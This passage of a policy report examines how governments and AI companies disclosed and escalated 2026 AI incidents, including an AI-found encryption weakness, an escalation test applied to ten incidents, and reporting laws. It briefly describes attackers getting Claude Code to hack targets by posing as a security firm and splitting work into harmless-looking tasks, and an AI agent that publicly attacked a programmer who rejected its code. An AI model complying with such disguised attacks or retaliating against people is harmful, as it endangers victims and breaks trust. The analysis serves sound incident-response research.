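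Anthropic followed normal disclosure practice for the flaws themselves. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, so it published only digital fingerprints of some of its reports. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a flaw but lets Anthropic prove later when it had the report. Anthropic promised to publish the reports within 135 days of telling the affected products' makers.

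No such practice existed for telling governments about the model. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks that week. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and published its results within days. The European Commission and most of the EU's national cybersecurity agencies had no access to it in the first weeks, while the European Central Bank prepared to question banks about the risk. Finance officials in Japan, India, South Korea and Singapore met with their banks or told them to strengthen their defences. Most of these officials could not try the model themselves, and neither could the banks they were asking to prepare for it.

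Wider access also had dangers. Bloomberg reported in April that a few unauthorised users had gained access to the model through a contractor's systems. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, partly because officials worried that the company lacked the computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use. The US government was now helping to decide which organisations could use the model to defend themselves.

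The US government also began examining models earlier. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of Britain's institute, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects US government networks, now examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. It also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Foreign governments have no say in these reviews, although their citizens will use the models that pass.

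China had even less access, because Anthropic already refused to serve companies under Chinese control. The New York Times reported in May that a representative of a Chinese think tank had asked Anthropic staff at a meeting in Singapore for Chinese access to the model and was refused. Anthropic had good reason to refuse, since attackers as well as defenders can use the model to find flaws. But Chinese hospitals run some of the same software as hospitals elsewhere, and the Chinese government had grounds to worry that American agencies would use the model against it.

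Some thought the danger was smaller than the announcement implied. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Better exploitation puts countries that install repairs slowly at greater risk, because attackers can study a published repair to see what was wrong, and a capable model shortens the time they need.

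The head start was short. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The same month, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned leaders in a joint statement to prepare for AI-powered attacks within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies gave a similar warning in an open letter, which named hospitals and water plants among the likely victims.

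By September, OpenAI had rated its model Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. It at first limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Two companies had now chosen staged release, and each decided who counted as trusted.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Software makers can often repair a flaw in weeks, but replacing encryption takes years because it is built into browsers, bank cards, satellites and factory equipment, and both ends of a connection have to change. Governments and companies had already begun to adopt post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers, but many thought they had until the 2030s to switch.

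On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

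| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| From the summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the NSA and CAISI that their work on the relevant mathematics is moving faster than expected |
| Not public | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) hears of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels |
| 2 December | Three US agencies tell the public that discoveries exist. Eight American technology companies back the call to change encryption |
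| 3 December | The NCSC confirms the discovery. Cloudflare, an American company that carries much of the web's traffic, has said by now that it received a briefing |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say publicly that they found the weaknesses |

The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and nobody has officially named the algorithms. Without the dates, outsiders can't work out how long other governments waited to be told. The first row of the table comes from VandeHei, who describes private conversations since the summer. If the main findings date from then, most countries heard about them several months after Washington.

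The public statements were hard to act on. In a statement published by the NSA, the three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive US networks the same day to "immediately accelerate" their move. The NSA's reason for haste, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), is that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. For a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 20 years, each month of delay does irreversible damage.

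The NCSC was calmer. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must change by the end of 2030 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027. A ministry in Jakarta or Warsaw could therefore choose between "immediately", mid-2027 and 2030, but didn't have the information that would explain why the dates differed.

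Bad timing made the confusion worse. On 30 November Anthropic had published unrelated research on lattices, a type of mathematics used in several post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers could read those papers and concluded within days that the attack wasn't practical. But many people assumed that the official warning two days later was about the same work. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to change quickly.

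In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worries that organisations rushing to replace their encryption could cause further disruption that outlasts the price swings. A rushed replacement can knock important systems offline, and a planned one costs much less. He also notes that NIST, the US standards agency, expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards in a short statement on 3 December but didn't seem to address the secret findings. Outsiders had to search the official guidance for clues about which algorithms were weak.

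European governments had the same problem with more at stake. EU countries complained that the US was not giving them full information, and officials had to reassure the public without reliable facts, according to Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности* (2026), an Azerbaijani summary of Politico's reporting. A few days later, *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) described a wider fear of having to rely on US intelligence agencies to judge whether Europe's systems are secure.

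That fear is reasonable because the NSA benefits from weaknesses in other countries' encryption. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. No foreign government takes part in it. Britain's confirmation gave other countries a second opinion, though from one of the NSA's closest partners.

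### Careful disclosure without slower research

Some US officials apparently wanted to control the research as well as the announcement. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography work and limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. On 7 December Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cited a Reuters report that the agency was considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at their findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work. VandeHei was less sure that all three had paused. The next day the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

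The argument for pausing the research is that its results could be stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could take the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. An unfinished attack stored on a company's servers may be more useful to a spy than to any defender.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts caution about publishing AI encryption research but opposes slowing it. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that people trust encryption because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. If American laboratories stop looking for weaknesses, others may find them and tell no one. Goldwasser co-founded a company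 that sells encryption products, but plenty of people without that interest agree with her. Geller's *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026) reports that both industry and independent experts think controls would harm national security. Castro's *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026), written for a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument.

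Goldwasser's argument is stronger for finding a weakness than for turning it into a working attack. Defenders need to know that an algorithm is failing, but they rarely need a program that breaks it, which is what a thief would want most. A government could reasonably ask a laboratory to stop once it has enough evidence to justify replacing the algorithm, and to keep that evidence under tight security. Openness can carry little risk when the target isn't in use. In July, for example, Anthropic published attacks that Mythos Preview had found on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither attack endangered any working system.

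### Deciding whom to tell, and how much

An official or company can decide by answering four questions, preferably in writing and within a day or two of the discovery.

1. How severe is it? Estimate the worst plausible damage, and what an attacker would need to cause it today. If attacks have begun, warn everyone who can protect themselves, even before a repair exists.
2. How long will repair take? Count until the slowest important users have installed the repair, which may be years after it becomes available.
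3. How likely is someone else to find it first? Ask how many other teams have similar tools and are looking in the same place.
4. Who can act on a warning? List what each possible recipient would do with it, and the least it would need to know.

The second and third questions have to be answered together. If the chance that somebody else finds a flaw is *p* per year, the chance that somebody finds it within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. Estimates of *p* for ordinary software flaws vary. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), put it at about 6% for one private collection, while Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated 15–20% the same year for a much broader set. The 50% in the table is an assumed value for a flaw that several AI companies could find with similar models.

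| Yearly chance of discovery | Someone else finds it within 3 months | Someone else finds it within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% | 88% |

Keeping a security flaw secret until it is fixed is fairly safe if the developer can fix it in three months, but a poor plan if the fix will take three years, because the secret may well get out before then.

The chance of a leak rises with the number of recipients. If each of 50 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. This is a good reason to keep the attack method from anyone who doesn't need it, but a weaker reason to withhold advice such as "replace this type of encryption by 2028", which helps a defender far more than an attacker.

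But even announcing that a flaw exists can help people find it. In July 2008 software makers jointly released fixes for a serious flaw in the system that translates web addresses, and its discoverer, Dan Kaminsky, asked others not to speculate about the details for a month. Someone worked them out in 13 days. Most of the large makers had fixes ready by then, but network owners who were slow to install them had less than the month they were counting on.

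| | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Encryption weaknesses, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | High, with many flaws open to attack at once | Potentially very high, but no immediate threat |
| Time to repair | Weeks for large software makers, years for old equipment | Years |
| Independent discovery | Likely within months, as rival models improved | Likely, since two companies found weaknesses separately |
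| Who can act | Software makers first, then anyone who runs their products | Every government and large organisation |
| What to share widely | The model's general abilities and the date when similar ones may be on sale | Which systems to change first, and by when |
| What to restrict | The model and details of unrepaired flaws | The methods and supporting evidence |

These answers imply that Anthropic was right to give Mythos Preview to the makers of widely used software first. It should have chosen them more by how many people use their software and less by where they are based. Foreign makers could have worked under the same security conditions as American ones. Anthropic could also have briefed national cybersecurity agencies abroad a week or two before the announcement. Those agencies could have told hospitals to install security fixes faster without having access to the model. An agency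 that wanted independent confirmation of the danger could have relied on a trusted tester, as many governments in effect did with Britain's published results.

The encryption case calls for much wider notice. Withholding the methods was sensible, and the companies did well to tell a government quickly. But the most useful advice, to move to published post-quantum standards, was already public policy in many countries. The US government could have sent allied governments a ranked list of systems to change, with target dates, well before 2 December. The list might have hinted that something had happened, but repair takes years and two companies already knew the secret, so a few extra months of preparation were probably worth that risk.

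Rival governments are harder to include, because the United States would not brief China through classified channels. Public advice still reaches them, and a direct US–China line could at least confirm that a warning is genuine. The home government shouldn't delay basic advice while it decides whether a discovery also counts as an incident that needs international handling.

Secrecy should also have an end date. The 5 December statement gave no date for disclosing the methods or the names of the algorithms. Ninety days would be far too short for encryption, but the companies and the US government could commit to a review every six months, with a presumption that they will name the affected algorithms once the most important systems have changed. Countries that have not been told the details would then know how long they have to plan without them and when to ask again.

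## Deciding when an AI incident needs an international response

Incident escalation means passing an incident from national to international handling. Asking other governments to help investigate or contain an incident is a bigger step than sending them general advice, because it takes up their staff and can alarm markets or expose a company's secrets. If an official escalates too late, other countries may lose their only chance to protect themselves, but they will soon ignore an official who escalates too often.

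Governments have no agreed test for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado summarise a test that their research team designed in 2026. It draws on AI laws and on the rules for disease outbreaks, bank failures and cyberattacks.

### Eight questions and three outcomes

An official answers eight questions in order and stops at the first one that produces an outcome. "Escalate" means the country needs others to help investigate or respond. "Alert" means other countries should know about a danger but don't yet have to act together. "Discard" means national authorities handle the event.

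1. Was AI a cause? If the evidence is weak, the official keeps the case open and looks for more.
2. Is the AI system in scope? Some laws leave out military and national-security uses.
3. Has one of three emergencies occurred? They are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. Any of them means immediate escalation, even without proof of harm.
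4. Is the event part of a pattern? Events count together if they share a cause and happen close together. The limit is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of victims, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. How bad is the harm? The official checks ten categories, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy, and rates each from 1 to 5. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any category means escalation.
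6. Is the harm crossing borders? Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading abroad, if stopping it requires action in another country or the damage is irreversible. Other harm that is spreading abroad calls for an alert.
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others? If so, the official escalates even if the event itself is over.
8. Was it a near miss? If severe harm was narrowly avoided and the same failure could happen in other systems, the official sends an alert.

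Read literally, the sixth question would require officials to escalate even very minor incidents. If a faulty AI bookkeeping tool cost one customer in Portugal and another in Peru a few hundred dollars each, the official would have to escalate because harm was confirmed in two countries. Requiring at least Level 3 (substantial harm) would prevent this while still covering most of the cases the question is meant to catch.

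### The test on ten incidents

The team tried the questions on ten real incidents. Five escalated, two led to alerts and three were discards.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | Severe harm in several countries |
| Sexual deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | Large numbers of victims in many countries |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Deaths, and use across borders |
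| Russian military intelligence's AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Linked events with severe combined harm |
| Russia-linked propaganda planted for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to reverse |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| AI agent that published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if it happened widely |
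| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI's failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not a cause |

Two of the three discards are questionable. In the ricin case, nobody knew whether AI had helped, and under the first question an uncertain case should stay open. Discarding the military case is odder. Gomez and Machado treat military use as out of scope, but the team's fuller account of the framework excludes no field and still discards this case as military. The team estimated its severity at Level 5, the highest of the ten cases, so it would have been escalated without the exclusion. The researchers suggest at least recording such cases and referring them to defence officials.

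The test also can't show how accurate the framework is, because the researchers chose the incidents themselves, two of the ten overlap, and there was no independent verdict to compare with theirs. The test is more useful for finding questions that two careful officials might answer differently.

### Espionage with Claude Code

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into organisations in several countries. It linked the group to the Chinese state. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and extracted data largely on its own, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. Anthropic counted about 30 targets and said a small number of the attacks succeeded. It closed the accounts,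 warned victims and authorities, and made the campaign public in November.

AI was clearly a cause, so the case passes the first question. It meets none of the three emergency conditions, because Anthropic could still cut the attackers off. The team found no earlier pattern but rated the harm to infrastructure and privacy at Level 4, so the case is escalated at the fifth question.

That rating relies heavily on Anthropic, which built the model, detected and investigated the attack, and published the findings. But even at Level 3, the case would still escalate at the sixth question because it harmed organisations in more than one country. International help would also have been useful after Anthropic closed the accounts, since the attackers could have moved to another company's model and victims abroad still had to check their systems.

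### Sexual deepfakes made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. In December 2025, users found that they could have it "undress" real people in photographs. At the peak, it produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The research group AI Forensics found that nearly a tenth of the material it recovered showed minors in sexual activities.

Governments responded within days, but separately. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, though both later restored access. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. France widened an existing inquiry and raided X's Paris offices, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents. India demanded compliance reports, Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop, and California's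 attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. xAI then blocked such images only where they were illegal, so people's protection depended on where they lived.

Just Security blames the lack of a channel for responding quickly and jointly, and proposes that national AI institutes exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. Faster warnings alone would probably have changed little, because the images were on a public network and regulators already knew about them. Shared data would have helped more. Only xAI knew how many requests it had refused and how many images showed children, and it would have found it harder to put off a dozen regulators asking for those figures together.

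Changing the law took much longer. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to ban "nudifier" apps. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, almost a year after the images began to spread.

The Grok case escalates under the framework, but the team gives two incompatible explanations. The first is that a single image might rate Level 2 or 3 in severity, but millions of them together reach Level 4 or 5. The second comes from the detailed scoring, where the images together reach only Level 3 and no category reaches Level 4. On those scores, the case doesn't escalate at the fifth question. It escalates at the sixth, because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations.

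The difference affects how early an official can act. xAI could count the images within hours, but confirming harm in two countries requires victims or regulators to come forward. Requiring that confirmation is also less reliable for other kinds of harm. For example, the known deaths and hospital admissions linked to chatbots come mostly from American reporting, although people use the same chatbots almost everywhere.

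The severity scale measures deaths, damage and money much better than humiliation or distress. The team recommends giving more weight to harm to vulnerable people. If an official raised the rating by one level when many victims were children, the Grok incident would move from Level 3 to Level 4 and escalate on severity. Adding up scores across categories would also escalate it, but could rate several minor harms as a catastrophe.

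### What the law requires, and how fast

Existing reporting rules have very different deadlines. The first five rows of the table cover AI, and the last two cover older systems from finance and public health.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority, which tells the European Commission |
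| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU code of practice for those models (voluntary) | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency office; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
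| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | State regulator |
| DORA, the EU's digital-resilience law for finance | A major computer incident | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | Financial regulator |
| International Health Regulations | An event that may be an international health emergency | 24 hours after the country assesses it | World Health Organization (WHO) |

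The EU AI Act defines a serious incident broadly. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

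It is doubtful that the high-risk reporting duty has any practical effect yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the duty's starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the Act. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the regulation postponed the main high-risk requirements, in some cases to December 2027, but did not change any dates it didn't specifically address. The reporting duty therefore seems to have started on time. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear which companies must report in the meantime.

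The duty to report serious incidents is already in force for the most capable general-purpose models. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its wording and notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code of practice adds deadlines, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. The Grok images would probably qualify as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, which would give xAI 15 days to report. The Claude Code campaign would probably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline.

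California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, after the Claude Code espionage campaign but while Grok was still producing the images. It probably didn't cover the images and probably wouldn't have covered the espionage. It treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Stolen weights or loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. The only incident that counts without any harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York defines incidents in much the same way but sets a shorter deadline, so it will get faster reports of the same rare events.

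DORA works better for serious events that aren't catastrophic. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious break-in that could cause data loss or crosses at least two of several thresholds. These include more than 100,000 affected clients, costs above €100,000 and effects in two or more EU countries. An effect abroad therefore counts towards escalation but isn't enough by itself, a safeguard that the framework's sixth question lacks. The EU's financial authorities then assess whether regulators in other member states need to know.

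The International Health Regulations require governments to notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For other events, officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must report the event if at least two answers are yes. A country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify the WHO.

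Each AI rule in the table requires a company to report to a government or the Commission, but none requires the recipient to warn a country outside the EU. For example, a company could report stolen model weights to California's emergency office on time without that report ever reaching Japan. Governments would have to agree separately on when to share such reports and through which offices.

### Four ways to miss an incident

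The first design fault is waiting for proven harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but not see what they do with the copy. If the law requires a report only after an injury, the developer may never get the evidence that would trigger one. The team would treat the theft itself as grounds for escalation, as in the third question. The code of practice already covers weight theft without requiring later harm, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

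Another fault is judging events one at a time. Grok's images show the problem, and California's law has the same fault because it refers to "a single incident". AI laws could copy DORA, which requires a financial firm to assess the combined effect of similar failures if they happen at least twice in six months with the same apparent cause. Combined effects are easier to assess inside one bank than across several AI companies, which rarely see one another's data. Gomez and Machado point out that some influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

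The framework's time limits can cause officials to miss even a clear pattern. Suppose three related attacks on days 1, 50 and 100 all use the same faulty software component. No two fall within 30 days of each other, so the official assesses each one alone. DORA's six-month period would link all three. Officials should at least be able to reopen old cases when new evidence connects them.

Legal wording can also be too vague to apply in a hurry. An engineer can quickly check whether someone has copied a file of model weights, but not whether an event infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and Machado recommend choosing measurable indicators in advance and testing them on real cases. For example, a regulator could require a company to report sexual deepfakes once it finds 100 such images of real people in a day, or a single one of a child, and lawyers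 could decide later whether anyone broke the law.

Gomez and Machado describe those three faults, and another version of the research adds a fourth: treating a continuous harm as a single event. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but if it contributes to some of them, the harm has no obvious start date and crosses borders continuously. Governments that used harm in several countries as the test for escalation would either escalate this harm permanently or learn to ignore it.

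The team proposes an approach modeled on banks, which expect some fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set limit. AI companies would first agree on categories, then measure continuously and report unusual changes. Even agreeing on categories is hard. Anthropic has measured conversations that may distort a user's beliefs or choices, while OpenAI has measured something different, so regulators can't combine their figures.

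Suppose a chatbot has 5 million weekly users in one country, and 70 in every 100,000, or 3,500 people, show signs of a crisis. If an update raises the rate to 91 in every 100,000, another 1,050 people are affected. A rule requiring a report after any monthly rise of 10% or more would catch that jump, but it would miss a rise of 2% a month, which adds up to 27% over a year. A second limit, set at 20% above the original rate, would catch the slow rise in the tenth month. Because a baseline shows only what is normal, regulators would still have to decide whether the original 3,500 was acceptable.

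### Reporting near misses

In January 2026, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, an AI agent platform, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, digital keys that could have let them take over AI agents, some with permission to make payments. Moltbook secured the database within hours of the researchers' warning. Under the framework, this incident warrants an alert because other agent platforms might have the same weakness. It would have warranted escalation if criminals had used the tokens to move money.

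Neither the EU AI Act nor California's law requires companies to report near misses as such. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, who worried that narrow incident definitions miss early warnings and broad ones create too much noise. It recommends requiring reports of severe incidents and providing voluntary channels for near misses.

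Voluntary reporting can work if people don't expect punishment. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems. Aviation authorities generally waive penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. AI companies have more to fear from publicity than pilots do, so a government that wants their reports should remove company names before sharing the lessons abroad. It also shouldn't rely on voluntary reports for the three emergencies in the framework, since a company that has just lost control of its model has strong reasons to keep quiet.

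### How many false alarms are worth accepting

More reports will also bring more false alarms. Suppose a national office reviews 200 events in a year, and 4 of them are serious enough to need an international response. Its trigger catches 75% of the serious events and wrongly flags 5% of the other 196. The office will send 3 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, and miss one serious event. Fewer than one in four of its alerts will be correct.

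The ratio is poor mostly because serious events are rare. If 40 of the 200 were serious, the same trigger would give 30 correct alerts and 8 false ones. An office that sends many false alarms may therefore still have a reasonable trigger.

The office could also make its trigger stricter or looser. The figures for these alternatives are invented too.

| Trigger | Serious events caught | Serious events missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
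|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 50%, wrongly flags 1% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 51% |
| Middle: catches 75%, wrongly flags 5% | 3 | 1 | 10 | 23% |
| Loose: catches 100%, wrongly flags 15% | 4 | 0 | 29 | 12% |

Moving from the middle trigger to the loose one catches one more serious event but adds about 20 false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a serious event costs more than about 20 times as much as a false alarm. If each false alarm wastes $200,000 of staff time across all the countries involved, the break-even point is about $4 million. A stolen frontier model could easily do more damage than that, but a faulty customer-service chatbot probably couldn't, so the same error rate won't suit every kind of incident.

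The calculation leaves out how false alarms affect trust. After the WHO declared an emergency over swine flu in April 2009 and the disease proved milder than feared, critics accused it of exaggerating the danger. In 2014, it did not declare an emergency over Ebola until August, more than four months after Guinea reported its outbreak. The epidemic killed over 11,000 people. The earlier criticism gave officials a reason to fear another false alarm, though it may not have caused the delay.

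A quick second check can reduce false alarms without making the first trigger stricter. Suppose a small team reviews, within a day, everything the loose trigger flags, and it keeps 95% of the serious events and removes 80% of the false alarms. On average, the office would then send 3.8 correct alerts and about 6 false ones, which is more correct alerts and fewer false ones than with the middle trigger. A delay of up to a day is acceptable for most deepfakes or faulty products but too long for stolen weights or a system its developer can't shut down, so those cases should skip the check.

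The framework's two levels of response also allow for different standards of accuracy. When an office issues an alert, it asks other countries only to read a page and check their own systems, so it is acceptable for the office to be wrong most of the time. It should be right much more often when it asks them to open investigations or use emergency powers.

Nobody yet knows how often offices misjudge AI incidents. An office can begin to measure its own error rate by recording every event it considers, including those it dismisses, and checking a year later which ones turned out to be serious. It should also ask partner countries what they saw, because harm from an event it dismissed may have appeared only abroad.

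## Warning other governments about an AI incident

An office that has decided to send an alert needs a contact abroad to receive it. A notification channel is an agreed line of communication between named offices, which governments use to warn each other of incidents such as the theft of model weights. Without one, an official has to find the right person during an emergency and may reach only an embassy's night switchboard. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI, but they have published very little about how it will work.

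### From Beijing to Shenzhen

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) had already called for a hotline in 2024, a few weeks after officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva. The Trump administration discussed AI with China at the Beijing summit in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. China's foreign ministry announced a government dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected discussions on the protocol to begin within four to eight weeks, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh, 2026), a July 2026 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an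 American think tank.

In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) reported that Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned only that the two teams had discussed AI.

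Six days later, after President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced an agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
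| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", so the U.S. and Chinese governments may mean the same thing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, though China's statement doesn't use it. The difference in wording could still matter in an emergency, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who took the word that way might not report a faulty hospital chatbot or a hijacked coding agent.

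Both statements also promise a "next" exchange, which suggests the governments count the New York talks as the first. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. A warning about an incident involving a military AI system might therefore go through a different channel, but neither government has explained how the two channels would work together.

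Bessent gave the fullest public description of the AI channel on 10 November. He expected the dialogue to cover testing models before release and keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that each government could use the channel to warn the other quickly when one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. That description doesn't clearly cover an attack on a hospital in China by an unidentified AI system, or an American discovery of a fault in a Chinese model.

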